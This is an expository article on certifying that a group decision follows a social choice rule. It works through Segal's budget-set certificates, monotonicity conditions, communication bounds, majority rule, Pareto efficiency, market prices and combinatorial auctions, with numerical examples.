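# Verifying that a collective decision follows a stated social choice rule

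## What it means to verify a collective decision

Social choice theory is the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision. It covers elections, juries, assigning junior doctors to hospitals, and dividing goods in an auction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to the eighteenth-century Frenchmen Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, and to the American economist Kenneth Arrow, who gave it a general framework in 1951. Much of the literature is about which rule a group should use. Verification is the narrower problem of proving to someone who does not know the members' preferences that a group's announced decision is one its announced rule selects.

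If everyone's preferences were published, anyone could verify the decision by applying the rule to them. Segal (2007) points out in *The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets* that this is often impractical. In an auction where people bid for bundles of objects, one bidder's full preferences include a value for every bundle, and thirty objects make over a billion bundles. People may also need effort to work out what they prefer, and they may worry about how the organiser or other participants will later use the information. These difficulties motivate interest in a short certificate, which is a message whose acceptance by those who check it proves that an alternative is one of those the rule selects.

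### Preferences, profiles and choice rules

An alternative is a full description of one possible decision, such as a winning candidate, a budget, or a complete assignment of workers to firms. A person's preference is, in the simplest case, a ranking of the alternatives from best to worst. When the strength of a preference matters, as it does with money, a utility function replaces the ranking and gives each alternative a number. A profile lists every participant's preference. Three alternatives allow six rankings without ties, so five voters can produce 6⁵ = 7,776 profiles.

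A choice rule F assigns to every profile R a subset F(R) of the set of alternatives X, containing the acceptable ones. The rule is single-valued if this subset always has exactly one member. Many rules are set-valued. The Pareto rule, for example, accepts an alternative unless there is another that every member of the group strictly prefers to it, and it usually accepts many. If a rule is single-valued, a proof that x is acceptable also proves that no other alternative is. Under a set-valued rule, y may be equally acceptable, so the proof doesn't explain why the group took x, and no certificate of compliance with the rule can check how whoever made that choice used their discretion.

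The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a rule in this sense is a mapping from inputs to outputs, and that different sets of instructions can produce the same mapping. A certificate therefore shows that the decision agrees with the mapping, but it is no evidence that the officials followed any particular procedure. For example, a returning officer who drew the winner from a hat, and happened to draw the right one, could support the result with a valid certificate.

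### Five voters and the Borda count

The Borda count is a voting rule that gives each alternative one point for every alternative ranked below it on each ballot. The highest total wins. With three candidates a first place is worth two points, a second place one and a last place nothing. (The encyclopedia's version starts the scale at one instead of zero, which with five voters adds five points to every total and changes no result.)

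Suppose five voters rank three candidates, a, b and c, in two profiles that differ only in how three of the voters order their second and third choices.

| | Three voters | Two voters | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballots 1 | a, b, c | b, c, a | 6 | 7 | 2 | b |
| Ballots 2 | a, c, b | b, c, a | 6 | 4 | 5 | a |

On Ballots 1, candidate a gets two points from each of three voters and none from the other two, for a total of six. Candidate b gets one point from each of the first three voters and two from each of the others, and wins with seven. On Ballots 2, the first three voters move b to last place, so b loses three points and a wins.

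A majority ranks a first on both sets of ballots, so a rule that elects the first choice of a majority picks a both times. The Borda count picks a only on Ballots 2, even though the two sets differ only in the order of b and c on ballots that rank a first.

### Who knows what

People use the word "verify" for at least three different jobs, and the same five voters can illustrate each of them.

Suppose the five voters have told nobody their rankings, so each knows only their own. An outsider who wants to know whether b is the Borda winner has to rely on the voters, each of whom can check only the part of the argument that concerns their own ranking. A certificate is short here if it is much shorter than a full statement of everyone's preferences. This follows Segal, who suggests calling a problem "hard" when it requires communication of the same order of magnitude as full revelation, and "easy"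 when it requires far less.

Suppose the five voters now fill in ballots and hand them to an election office. The office holds the whole profile, and the voters are no longer needed. The outsider has the announced result and perhaps some access to the file. The outsider wants to avoid reading every ballot and repeating the count, so "short" means short compared with a recount, in both length and working time. Computational and cryptographic proofs are used in this setting. They start from the file, so if a clerk has entered a ballot wrongly, even a flawless proof about the file will reproduce the error.

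For the remaining job, let a, b and c be three answers that a chatbot might give, and let a company pay the five people to compare them. The company fits a reward model to the comparisons and uses that model's scores to train the chatbot. Each of the five knows their own taste, the company holds the comparisons and the training records, and the outsider sees only what the finished chatbot writes. A certificate would be short if it let the outsider check the result without reading all the comparisons or repeating the training. There may be no rule to check against unless the company has said which one it intends the training to carry out. The output alone shows very little, because a chatbot that gives answer a is consistent with both majority rule on Ballots 1 and the Borda count on Ballots 2.

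A result about one of these settings needs further argument before it applies to another. For example, a theorem that every certificate must disclose much about private preferences does not limit how fast a computer can check a proof about a file that already contains those preferences.

### The announcer and the outsider

Economists and computer scientists separately arrived at a standard thought experiment for private preferences. An announcer knows the preferences of everyone in the group (Segal calls this figure an omniscient oracle), and an outsider knows the rule but nobody's preferences. The announcer broadcasts a message to prove that x is acceptable. Each person accepts or rejects the message by comparing it only with their own preferences. If everyone accepts, the outsider must be able to conclude that x belongs to F(R).

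Sherstov and Brown (2012), in *Nondeterminism*, lecture notes on the two-person version of the problem, give the two conditions that such a scheme must meet. It must be complete, meaning that whenever the claim is true, some message makes the checkers accept. It must also be sound, meaning that when the claim is false, no message makes them accept. Because of soundness, the outsider does not need to trust the announcer, but they do need to trust the checkers, whom the model assumes to judge the message by their actual preferences. For set-valued rules, Segal distinguishes a weaker and a stronger form of completeness. A scheme "realizes" the rule if in every profile it can certify at least one acceptable alternative, and "fully realizes" it if it can certify all of them.

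For Ballots 2, the announcer could say, "The decision is a, and voters 1, 2 and 3 each rank a first." Those three voters check their own ballots and accept, and the other two have nothing to object to. If the rule elects the first choice of a majority, the message is a sound certificate. It names one of three candidates and one of the ten possible trios of voters, so there are thirty possible messages. Encoding one takes five bits, while writing out all five rankings would take thirteen.

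Under the Borda count, the same message does not prove that a wins, because everyone would also accept it on Ballots 1, where b wins. Any Borda certificate for a on Ballots 2 must contain something that at least one of the three would reject if they ranked b above c. It must therefore include information about the order of the losing candidates b and c, which the majority certificate leaves out.

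Let Aᵢ(m) be the set of preferences with which person i would accept message m. Since each person answers alone, the profiles in which all n people accept form the product set A₁(m) × … × Aₙ(m), which computer scientists call a rectangle. The message certifies x exactly when x is acceptable at every profile in that rectangle. If everyone accepts m at each of two profiles, everyone therefore also accepts it at any profile that takes some people's preferences from the first and the rest from the second. If m certifies x, then x must be acceptable at these combined profiles too. Most proofs that certificates must be long use this property.

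Economists call the requirement that people answer from their own preferences "privacy preservation". The name is misleading because, as Segal warns, the requirement doesn't limit how much the message reveals. Disclosure is measured by the size of the rectangle. The more profiles in which everyone would accept a message, the less the outsider learns from their acceptance.

### Why a certificate's length bounds every real procedure

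Segal describes this form of communication, which relies on an omniscient announcer, as "patently unrealistic", but he uses it because it gives a lower bound on the communication that realistic procedures need. If a procedure has people send messages in turn, over any number of rounds, until it reaches an acceptable alternative, the announcer could instead broadcast the complete transcript. Each person would then check whether they would have sent the messages attributed to them, given their own preferences and the earlier messages. If everyone agrees, the procedure would have produced that transcript, and its final line is an acceptable alternative. Every transcript is therefore a certificate, so in the worst case, finding a decision takes at least as much communication as certifying one.

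A small auction illustrates the bound. Segal's survey chapter, *Communication in Economic Mechanisms*, considers one object and two people, each of whom values it at 0, 1, 2 or 3. The rule gives the object to whoever values it more, and either person may have it if they tie. If both announce their values, they send four bits. If the first announces a value and the second then names the winner, they send three. An auction with a rising price takes between one and three bits, depending on the values. The procedure of Segal's that uses the fewest bits needs two. The first person says "low" (0 or 1) or "high" (2 or 3), and the second names the winner. After "low", the second person takes the object unless their own value is 0, and after "high", they take it only if their own value is 3.

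Could a cleverer procedure manage with fewer? Counting certificates shows that it could not. Write the two values as a pair, first person's value first. At (1, 0) and at (3, 2) the object must go to the first person. No single message can certify that at both, because a first person with value 1 and a second person with value 2 would each accept it, and at (1, 2) the object belongs to the second person. So the announcer needs at least two messages that award the object to the first person and, by symmetry, two that award it to the second. Four messages take two bits, and four are enough:

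- The first person gets it, because the second values it at 0.
- The first person gets it, because the first values it at 2 or more and the second at 2 or less.
- The second person gets it, because the first values it at 1 or less and the second at 1 or more.
- The second person gets it, because the second values it at 3.

Each message amounts to a price at which the winner is willing to buy and the loser is not. Segal's main theorems extend this observation far beyond auctions, replacing prices with budget sets (the alternatives offered to each person).

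In this auction the floor equals the communication actually needed, but the two can be far apart. In a standard example, two people each hold a string of n binary digits. To certify that the strings differ, the announcer names one position and the first person's digit there. The first person accepts if that digit is right, and the second accepts if their own digit is the opposite. *Nondeterminism* and *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) both analyse this problem, and the latter gives an upper bound of log₂ n + 1 bits, or 21 bits for strings a million digits long. Sherstov and Brown show that without an announcer, the two people may have to exchange n + 1 bits to settle whether their strings match, or 1,000,001 bits for strings of the same length.

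Certificates for the opposite claim, that the two strings are identical, need at least n bits. A proof that a decision is right can therefore be much shorter or much longer than a proof that it is wrong. Sherstov and Brown also report that, for yes-or-no questions put to two people, if both the claim and its denial have short certificates, then some ordinary procedure answers the question with the two people exchanging at most a constant times the product of the two certificate lengths in bits.

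In elections, the announcer's knowledge does little to reduce the communication needed. Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Communication Complexity of Common Voting Rules*, studied eleven rules, including the Borda count. For each, they constructed a procedure that finds the result and proved a lower bound on communication that holds even when an announcer supplies the message. For nine of the rules, the two figures match up to a constant factor, so certifying a winner requires as much communication in the worst case as finding one, up to that factor. The exceptions are the single transferable vote and maximin, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is best.

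## Budget equilibria and the rules they can certify

In the one-object auction, every certificate the announcer needed was in effect a price. Segal's 2007 paper shows how far this generalises. For some rules, every possible certificate contains something that functions as a price, while for others people can prove that a decision is right without revealing anything like a price.

### Prices as a way of communicating

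Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that each person holds only a small part of the knowledge an economy depends on, and that no "central board" could collect it all and then issue orders. In his example, the price of tin rises because a source of supply has disappeared or somebody has found a new use for the metal, and thousands of users economise although hardly any of them know which happened. Hayek compared prices only with central planning, so he left open whether some third arrangement could do as well.

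As Segal points out, the two welfare theorems do not settle this either. The first shows that suitable prices are enough to prove an allocation Pareto efficient. The second shows that someone who knows everything about the economy can construct such prices for any efficient allocation, but that person could also impose the allocation directly, without using prices.

In the 1970s economists began to count how many real numbers a message has to contain. Leonid Hurwicz and, in *The Informational Size of Message Spaces*, Mount and Reiter (1974) studied economies in which people exchange divisible goods and like a mixture of two bundles at least as much as the worse of the two. Segal reports that they showed that no continuous method of verifying efficiency uses fewer numbers than announcing competitive prices and an allocation. *The Competitive Allocation Process Is Informationally Efficient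 Uniquely* (Jordan 1982) added that this is the only mechanism with messages this small among those that leave every consumer at least as well off as before trading and meet some regularity conditions.

These results did not rule out a method that avoids prices by being discontinuous or using slightly longer messages. They covered only Pareto efficiency. Their continuity condition also excluded messages that announce discrete decisions, such as who gets which job, so they did not apply to most of the problems that designers of auctions and matching schemes care about. Segal asked which goals and kinds of preferences force a group to reveal prices, and what the least revealing prices look like.

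### Budget sets in place of prices

Prices determine what else a shopper could have bought. Segal's scheme specifies each person's options without prices, so it can also apply to elections. The announcer proposes an alternative x and gives each person i a budget set Bᵢ, which can be any set of alternatives. Each person then says whether they strictly prefer anything in Bᵢ to x.

The formal version uses the lower contour set, which contains everything that a person ranks no higher than x:

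L(x, Rᵢ) = {y ∈ X : person i likes x at least as much as y}.

Person i accepts the message (B₁, …, Bₙ, x) exactly when Bᵢ ⊆ L(x, Rᵢ). The message is a budget equilibrium at the profile R if everyone accepts it.

On Ballots 2, the lower contour set of a is {a, b, c} for each of the three voters who rank a first and {a} for the two who rank it last. The majority certificate that names those three is therefore a budget equilibrium in which each of them has the budget set {a, b, c} and each of the others has {a}. The budget set {a} places no restriction on a voter's preferences, because nobody strictly prefers a to itself.

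A budget set is a hypothetical offer that only determines which comparisons the voter has to confirm. A voter whose budget set contains b has no right to b and cannot get it by refusing the message.

### Rules that budget sets can certify

The economist Eric Maskin introduced Maskin monotonicity for a different purpose, in work on strategic behaviour (Nash implementation). A rule F satisfies it if, for all profiles R and R′, whenever F selects x at R and L(x, Rᵢ) ⊆ L(x, R′ᵢ) for every person i, F also selects x at R′. This means that a selected alternative stays selected if, for each person, it is still at least as good as everything it was at least as good as before.

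Budget sets can certify every acceptable alternative at every profile exactly when the rule is Maskin monotonic. The proof starts from a profile R and an alternative x that the rule selects there. Among the budget messages for x that everyone would accept at R, the most demanding one gives each person their whole lower contour set, Bᵢ = L(x, Rᵢ). Enlarging a budget set can turn an acceptance into a refusal but never the reverse, so if any of these messages certifies x, the most demanding one does too.

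Everyone would accept the message at exactly those profiles R′ where L(x, Rᵢ) ⊆ L(x, R′ᵢ) for every i. The message is a certificate if and only if the rule selects x at all of these profiles, which is what Maskin monotonicity requires.

Some rules fail the condition because they go against what people want. Segal's survey chapter gives the example of a reversed auction rule, which awards the object to whoever values it less. Suppose the announcer names a price and awards the object to the second person. If the second person's value then rises to 3 and the first person's falls to 0, both still accept, but the reversed rule would give the object to the first person. In another of his examples, the rule is efficient but the winner must pay the loser half the winner's own value, so that the two end up equally well off. A winner whose value rises will still accept any budget message they accepted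 before, although under the rule they now owe more. The Borda count also fails, because when Ballots 2 change to Ballots 1, no candidate overtakes candidate a on any ballot, yet a loses.

Segal does not claim that this theorem is new and lists equivalent results going back to the 1980s. The theorem shows only that budget sets are sufficient, so another kind of certificate might be shorter or reveal less.

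### When every certificate reveals budget sets

An example with one person and three alternatives, a, b and c, shows that this worry is justified. The rule accepts anything but the person's worst alternative. (If there are ties, it accepts any alternative that is at least as good as one of the other two.) This rule is Maskin monotonic. To certify a with a budget set, the announcer has to offer at least {a, b} or {a, c}, so the person must confirm that a is at least as good as a particular alternative, either b or c.

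But the person could simply confirm that a is not their worst alternative, which is true under four of the six possible rankings: abc, acb, bac and cab. They would accept the budget set {a, b} under only three of these. From the confirmation, the outsider would know that a is acceptable but not which alternative the person ranks below it, and so could not write down a budget set that proves a is acceptable. The only set the person would accept under all four rankings is {a}, and they would accept that even if a were their worst.

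Budget sets help here mainly by reducing disclosure, not the number of messages. Two messages are enough to certify one acceptable alternative for each ranking, with or without budget sets. If the announcer must be able to certify every acceptable alternative, three messages are enough without budget sets, compared with six with them.

Intersection monotonicity is the stronger condition that excludes such cases. Suppose F selects x at every profile in a product set A₁ × … × Aₙ, such as the set of profiles at which everyone accepts a given message. For each person, take the intersection of L(x, Rᵢ) over all the preferences Rᵢ in Aᵢ. These are the alternatives that x is certain to match or beat in that person's eyes. F is intersection monotonic if it also selects x at every profile R′ such that, for each i,

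⋂ L(x, Rᵢ) ⊆ L(x, R′ᵢ), with the intersection taken over all Rᵢ in Aᵢ.

If each Aᵢ has just one member, this is Maskin's condition again.

Segal's main theorem is that F is intersection monotonic if and only if every certificate for F reveals a budget equilibrium that is itself a certificate. When everyone accepts a certificate for x, the outsider learns only that each person i's preference lies in Aᵢ. The outsider can then be sure that i would accept a given budget set only if that set lies inside L(x, Rᵢ) for every Rᵢ in Aᵢ. The largest such set is the intersection of these L(x, Rᵢ). Larger budget sets prove more, so if any budget sets the outsider can deduce certify x, the intersections do. The intersections certify x exactly when F selects x at every profile where everyone would accept them, which is the condition that intersection monotonicity imposes. To test a rule for intersection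 monotonicity, it is enough to vary one person's preferences at a time.

Intersection monotonicity can be much more demanding than Maskin's condition. In another of Segal's examples, one person ranks lotteries over a fixed list of prizes by expected utility. Let x be a lottery that gives every prize some chance. The lotteries the person likes no more than x fill one side of a flat surface through x, and neither of two different regions like this can contain the other. Leaving aside someone who is indifferent to everything, preferences can therefore never change in the way Maskin's condition describes, so every rule that selects only lotteries like x satisfies it trivially. Intersection monotonicity still requires that if such a rule selects x for the utility functions u and u′, it also selects x for every weighted sum of the two with non-negative weights, because a lottery that is no better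 than x under both is no better under the sum.

The theorem also covers real procedures, because the transcript of any procedure is a certificate. Under an intersection monotonic rule, any auction, ballot or negotiation that always reaches an acceptable alternative gives an observer enough information to construct budget sets that prove the result. Segal finds this striking because he assumes that participants would answer any question sincerely. Budget sets are commonly used to deal with selfish behavior, but here they arise only because each person's preferences are private.

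Even under an intersection monotonic rule, finding an acceptable alternative can take far more communication than certifying one. In one of Segal's examples, two managers must choose a pair of workers. One manager, who alone knows which language each worker speaks, wants a pair with a common language. The other wants both workers to come from a group whose membership only that manager knows. Each of the 3m workers speaks one language; m languages have two speakers and another m have one. The group has 2m + 1 members and there are only 2m languages, so at least two members must share one. The announcer can certify a suitable pair by naming it, which takes about twice the logarithm of the number of workers. Without an announcer, the amount the managers must communicate grows in proportion to the number of workers.

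### Rules defined by who can object

Segal shows that a large family of rules is intersection monotonic. Each rule in this family specifies, for each alternative x and each group of people S, a blocking set of alternatives that S may put forward against x. The rule selects x unless some group's blocking set for x contains an alternative that every member of the group strictly prefers to x.

| Rule | Who can block x | With what |
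|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency | Everyone together | Any feasible alternative |
| Approximate efficiency | Everyone together | Only alternatives that waste a fixed amount of resources |
| Guaranteed status quo | Any one person | The status quo |
| Majority rule | Any majority | Any feasible alternative |
| Core | Any group | Whatever it can bring about with its own share of power or money |
| Stable matching | Any group of workers and firms | Matchings it can reach by ending matches, or by making new ones among its own members |
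| No envy | Any one person | The same allocation, except that this person has traded places with somebody |

A group that wants several of these at once can take all the blocking sets together, and the combined rule still belongs to the family.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose such a rule selects x at every profile in a product set A₁ × … × Aₙ, and R′ meets the condition on intersections, but the rule does not select x at R′. Then at R′ some group S can block x with an alternative y that all its members strictly prefer. For each member i, y lies outside L(x, R′ᵢ), and therefore outside the intersection. So Aᵢ contains a preference under which i strictly prefers y to x. Because the set is a product, these preferences occur together in one of its profiles. S can block x at that profile, which contradicts the assumption that the rule selects x there.

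The argument works because all the members of S object with the same alternative. Segal, building on a suggestion by Ariel Rubinstein, describes rules as logical formulas, which makes the point easier to see. A Maskin monotonic rule gives each alternative x a list of tests. Each test consists of statements of the form "person i likes x at least as much as y", and x passes the test if at least one is true. The rule selects x if x passes every test. Under Pareto efficiency, each rival y has one test, which contains one statement about y for every person.

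The rule "anything but the worst" has a test with two statements about the same person, one for each rival. That person can confirm that at least one statement is true without revealing which. Two people cannot do this jointly, because they answer separately. If each might accept while their own statement is false, both statements might be false, so the message would not prove that either is true. One of them therefore has to commit to a particular comparison, which goes into their budget set. A rule is intersection monotonic exactly when it can be written so that no test includes two rivals for the same person. In the blocking family, each test concerns a single rival. A few intersection monotonic rules fall outside the family, such as one that accepts x if the first person likes it at least as much as y or the second likes it at least as much as z. Segal sees no clear economic use for them.

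The word "strictly" in the definition of blocking matters. A stricter version of Pareto efficiency rejects x whenever some alternative makes one person better off and nobody worse off. Suppose one person prefers a to b and another prefers b to a, so that a is efficient under this version too. If the first person becomes indifferent, a has not fallen below any alternative in anyone's ranking, but the stricter rule now rejects it because b is better for one person and worse for nobody. The stricter rule is therefore not even Maskin monotonic. The two versions agree when nobody has ties, or when everybody always wants more of some divisible good such as money.

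### How large the budget sets should be

Budget sets can be too small or too large. If everyone's budget set contains only x, everyone accepts whatever their preferences are, so the message certifies x only if the rule always selects it. If everyone's budget set contains every alternative, unanimous acceptance shows that x is everybody's favourite. This is enough to certify x under any rule in the table, but it discloses more than those rules require, and in most profiles no alternative is everybody's favourite. The least informative certificate has budget sets just large enough to prove that the rule selects x.

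Segal gives a procedure for finding one. Start with any certificate for x and go through the people in turn. For each person, hold everyone else's budget set fixed and ask with which preferences of this person the rule would still select x. Then replace their budget set with the intersection of the lower contour sets that belong to those preferences. Written as a formula, the procedure stops at budget sets for which

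Bᵢ = L(x, Rᵢ) = ⋂ L(x, R′ᵢ), over all R′ᵢ such that x ∈ F(R′ᵢ, R₋ᵢ).

R₋ᵢ stands for the preferences of everyone except i, and R is a profile at which x is only just acceptable, meaning that the rule would no longer select x if it fell any further in anyone's ranking. Intersection monotonicity guarantees that the smaller sets still certify x. Under "anything but the worst", the same step would shrink the budget set to {a}, and the proof would fail.

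One round is enough. Once the first person's set is as small as the other sets allow, shrinking the others only increases what the first set must prove, so nothing more can be removed from it.

The result depends on the order. Suppose five voters use majority rule, all prefer a to b, and each starts with b in their budget set. The procedure can remove b from voter 1's set and then from voter 2's, because three voters are still known to prefer a, which is a majority. It has to stop there, because if only two voters were known to prefer a, the other three might prefer b. The proof then relies on the preferences of voters 3, 4 and 5. If the procedure had started with voter 5 and worked backwards, the proof would have relied on those of voters 1, 2 and 3. The two certificates reveal the preferences of different groups of voters, and neither is less informative than the other.

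When the outsider already knows something about people's preferences, different budget sets can amount to the same question. For example, if the outsider knows that everyone prefers more money to less, adding wasteful alternatives to a budget set changes nobody's answer. In such cases, Segal uses the largest of the equivalent sets.

The procedure also yields lower bounds on the length of certificates. If each person's lower contour set at a profile is exactly the budget set that the procedure produces, then x has only one least informative certificate at that profile, apart from equivalent versions. If the rule selects only x there, the announcer needs that certificate. The number of these indispensable certificates is a lower bound on the number of messages in any scheme.

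### Majority rule with five voters

Condorcet's version of majority rule selects a candidate if no majority prefers any other candidate. Segal's papers do not work out how much communication the rule requires for a small electorate, but his procedure applies directly. With five voters, no majority prefers b to a if at least three voters like a at least as much as b. The least informative certificate therefore names exactly three such voters for each rival to a, and they can be different voters for different rivals.

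| Voter | Ballot | Budget set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | {a, b, c} |
| 2 | b, a, c | {a, c} |
| 3 | c, a, b | {a, b} |
| 4 | b, a, c | {a, c} |
| 5 | c, a, b | {a, b} |

Candidate a beats both b and c by three votes to two, although only one voter ranks a first. Voters 1, 3 and 5 confirm that they rank a above b, and voters 1, 2 and 4 confirm that they rank a above c. If a dropped below another candidate on any of the five ballots, it would lose to that candidate. Voter 1 would accept their part of the message with two of the six possible rankings, and each of the other voters would accept theirs with three. Everyone would therefore accept the message at 2 × 3⁴ = 162 of the 7,776 possible profiles, and the outsider learns only that the true profile is one of these.

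There are ten ways to choose three supporters out of five voters. Doing this for each of two rivals gives 100 combinations, so once the winner is known, the rest of the certificate takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. All five ballots together take about 12.9. It is fairer to count naming the winner too, which gives 300 possible messages, or about 8.2 bits. With ten candidates instead of three, the full certificate takes about 33 bits and the ballots about 109. Adding voters does not help in the same way, because the announcer still has to say something about almost every voter. With three candidates and 1,001 voters, the certificate takes about 1,993 bits and the ballots about 2,588.

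All these certificate lengths are upper bounds. For five voters and three candidates, 300 messages are enough, but a smaller collection might also be enough.

Majority rule may also select nothing. Suppose two voters rank the candidates a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, a, b. Then a beats b by three votes to two, b beats c by four to one, and c beats a by three to two. Every candidate loses to another, so there is nothing to certify. Segal mentions a general remedy, which is to treat every alternative as acceptable wherever the rule selects none. With this change, majority rule is no longer Maskin monotonic, and budget sets can no longer certify all its decisions. In the example, all three candidates become acceptable. If the two voters who rank a last then swap b and c, c beats both rivals and becomes the only acceptable candidate. Candidate a is no longer acceptable,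 even though no voter has moved a below another candidate.

### Pareto efficiency with a guaranteed status quo

Certifying Pareto efficiency alone takes little communication. The announcer can name the first person's favourite alternative, and only that person has to confirm it. No other alternative can be strictly better for everyone, because none is strictly better for the first person. With ten alternatives, this takes log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits, but it makes the first person a dictator.

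A natural safeguard is to guarantee that nobody does worse than under some status quo, x₀. The rule then selects x if nobody strictly prefers x₀ to x and no alternative is strictly better than x for everyone. Segal calculates exactly how much communication is needed to certify that x meets both conditions when people may rank the alternatives in any order.

Each participant has to confirm that x is at least as good as x₀, so x₀ belongs in every budget set. For every other alternative y, at least one participant has to like x at least as much as y, so y belongs in at least one budget set. In the least informative certificate, y is in exactly one, so the budget sets divide the alternatives other than x and x₀ among the participants.

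Let N be the number of people and X the number of alternatives. If the proposal is the status quo itself, each of the other X − 1 alternatives can go to any of the N people, which gives N^(X−1) certificates. If the proposal is something else, there are X − 1 choices for it, and the remaining X − 2 alternatives can each go to any of the N people. The total is

N^(X−1) + (X − 1) · N^(X−2) = N^(X−2) · (N + X − 1).

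The announcer needs every one of them. Take any of these certificates, and suppose that each person's lower contour set for x is exactly their budget set, with x₀ immediately below x in every ranking if the two are different. Every other alternative is in somebody's budget set, and that person ranks it below the status quo. Only x and x₀ therefore respect the guarantee, and if they differ, everyone prefers x. The rule selects x and nothing else. No other division of the rivals would pass at this profile, because it would have to put some rival in the budget set of a person who prefers that rival to x. Taking the logarithm of the total gives the cost in bits:

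(X − 2) log₂ N + log₂(N + X − 1).

For three people and ten alternatives there are 78,732 certificates, so specifying one takes about 16.3 bits. That is about a quarter of the roughly 65 bits needed for three full rankings, but the guarantee makes the certificate about five times as long as the dictator's.

The certificate's length grows roughly in proportion to the number of alternatives, and the length of a full ranking grows only slightly faster. With three people and 1,000 alternatives, the certificate takes about 1,592 bits, compared with about 25,600 for all three rankings and 10 for the name of the chosen alternative. Segal regards this as hard because the amount of communication is comparable to one person disclosing their entire ranking. There can be far more than 1,000 alternatives when each one is a way of dividing objects among people. Three people can divide ten objects in 59,049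 ways, and if they may rank those divisions in any order, a certificate takes nearly 94,000 bits.

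## Dividing goods and matching workers to firms

When a group divides goods or fills jobs, the outsider usually knows something about its members' preferences in advance. People who share goods tend to care only about their own share and to prefer more to less. Workers may care which firm hires them but not who works elsewhere. Segal applied his procedure for shrinking budget sets to four problems of this kind. Only one leads to ordinary prices, and in two the certificate is impractically long.

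### Divisible goods and ordinary prices

Suppose N people share fixed amounts of L divisible goods. Their preferences are convex, meaning that a mixture of two bundles is at least as good as the worse of the two. Segal also assumes that indifference curves have no kinks, so each person has a definite rate at which they would trade small amounts of one good for another.

If everyone has some of every good, an allocation is efficient exactly when these rates agree. If one person would give up two loaves for a litre of milk and another would part with a litre for one loaf, both can gain by trading. The budget sets therefore have to be just large enough to establish each person's rate. With convex preferences, the smallest such set for person i is

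Bᵢ = {y : p · yᵢ ≤ p · xᵢ},

where p lists one price for each good and is the same for everyone. The set contains every bundle that costs no more than the one the person already has, so the procedure arrives at market prices without assuming them. The assumption about kinks matters here. Segal gives an example with two people and two goods in which a kinked indifference curve allows a least informative certificate that is not equivalent to any prices.

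Describing an allocation takes (N − 1)L numbers, because the last person gets whatever remains, and prices take another L − 1, because only relative prices matter. The announcer can use fewer numbers by choosing which efficient allocation to certify. Giving everything to one person would take no communication, so Segal requires that everyone receive some minimum amount. The announcer can then fix a starting share for each person in advance and certify only allocations that people could reach from these shares by trading at the announced prices. Each person's bundle must cost as much as their starting share, so the outsider can work out one quantity in each bundle from the others. This reduces the total to N(L − 1) numbers.

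For example, suppose two people each start with one unit of each of two goods. The announcer says that the goods have equal prices and that the first person ends up with 1.5 units of the first good. The first person must then have 0.5 units of the second good, and the second person gets what is left, so the price ratio and the first person's amount of the first good are enough to specify the whole certificate.

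Segal uses a fooling set to prove that no scheme can use fewer numbers. A fooling set is a collection of profiles in which no two can share a certificate, so the announcer needs a separate message for each profile. Segal's set consists of the profiles in which each person always spends a fixed fraction of their budget on each good. In the example, the first person spends 1.5 out of 2 on the first good, so their fraction for that good must be three quarters. Every fraction can be calculated from prices and quantities in this way, so two different profiles cannot have the same certificate. Each of the N people has L − 1 fractions that can vary freely, which makes N(L − 1) in total.

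Hurwicz and Mount and Reiter had found the same figure, but Segal does not need their continuity condition. He does have to rule out packing several numbers into one, for instance by interleaving their digits. He treats two messages as close only if people would accept them at similar profiles, so a code in which a tiny error completely changes the meaning doesn't count as using fewer numbers. With 100 people and 10 goods, the certificate contains 900 numbers, whereas no finite list of numbers could describe every preference of this kind.

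### Indivisible objects with money

When objects are indivisible, setting one price per object is often not enough to achieve the best division. Suppose a pair of gloves is to be divided between two people. The first values the pair at 3 and a single glove at nothing. The second values one glove at 2 and has no use for another. The first person should get both, because that gives a total value of 3 and every other division gives 2. To stop the second person wanting a glove, each glove must cost at least 2, but then the pair costs at least 4 and the first person no longer wants it.

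Segal assumes that money can change hands and, in his main results on communication, that a person's utility is the value of what they get plus the money they receive. A division k is then efficient if its total value is at least as high as that of any other division. The least informative certificate gives each person i their own price pᵢ(k′) for every division k′, and the person accepts if

vᵢ(k) − pᵢ(k) ≥ vᵢ(k′) − pᵢ(k′) for every k′.

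Each division's prices, added up across people, must come to the same total. When the outsider adds up everyone's inequalities, the prices then cancel, which proves that no division has a higher total value than k. If the prices for a rival division added up to more, that division might still be better, and if they added up to less, people would have to reveal more than the proof requires.

For the gloves, the first person can face a price of 2 for the pair and nothing for a single glove, while the second faces a price of 2 for either one glove or both. Neither wants to change. The first person could have a single glove free, but it is worthless to them. The two people's prices add up to 2 for every division.

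With L objects and two people, the announcer has to give one person's price for every bundle except the empty one, and the other person's prices follow from the constant total. That makes 2^L − 1 numbers, or 1,048,575 for 20 objects. The fooling set that proves this many are necessary consists of profiles in which every division has the same total value. Here is one such profile with two objects, A and B.

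| First person gets | Value to first | Second person gets | Value to second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | A and B | 6 | 6 |
| A | 3 | B | 3 | 6 |
| B | 4 | A | 2 | 6 |
| A and B | 6 | Nothing | 0 | 6 |

Any division is efficient at such a profile, but the certificate must still reveal all of the values. Let v and v′ be the first person's values at two of these profiles, and suppose that one message certifies division k at both. Everyone would also accept the message if the first person had the values v and the second person had their values from the other profile, so k must be efficient in that case too. The total value of each division would then be v − v′ plus a constant, so k maximizes v − v′. Exchanging the two profiles shows that k also maximizes v′ − v. The difference is therefore the same for every division, and since the empty bundle is worth nothing in both profiles,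 v and v′ are identical.

Finding an efficient division takes no more numbers than certifying one. The first person can announce their value for every bundle, and the second can then choose the best division. Segal attributes the result for auctions to his earlier work with the computer scientist Noam Nisan. They also examined how much less bidders need to communicate if the outsider knows that their values have a simpler form.

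### Accepting a small loss

In auctions of many objects, settling for a division that is only close to efficient does not dramatically reduce the communication required. Segal points to other economies, with divisible goods and preferences that are not convex, in which tolerating a very small loss of efficiency does.

Let every value lie between 0 and 1. If the organiser lets one of N bidders choose the division, the total value falls short of the maximum by at most N − 1, because each of the others can lose at most 1. Segal considers K divisions that the bidders may value in any way within these limits, and proves that any better guarantee takes at least

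(K − 1) log₂(1 + 1/(N − 1)) bits.

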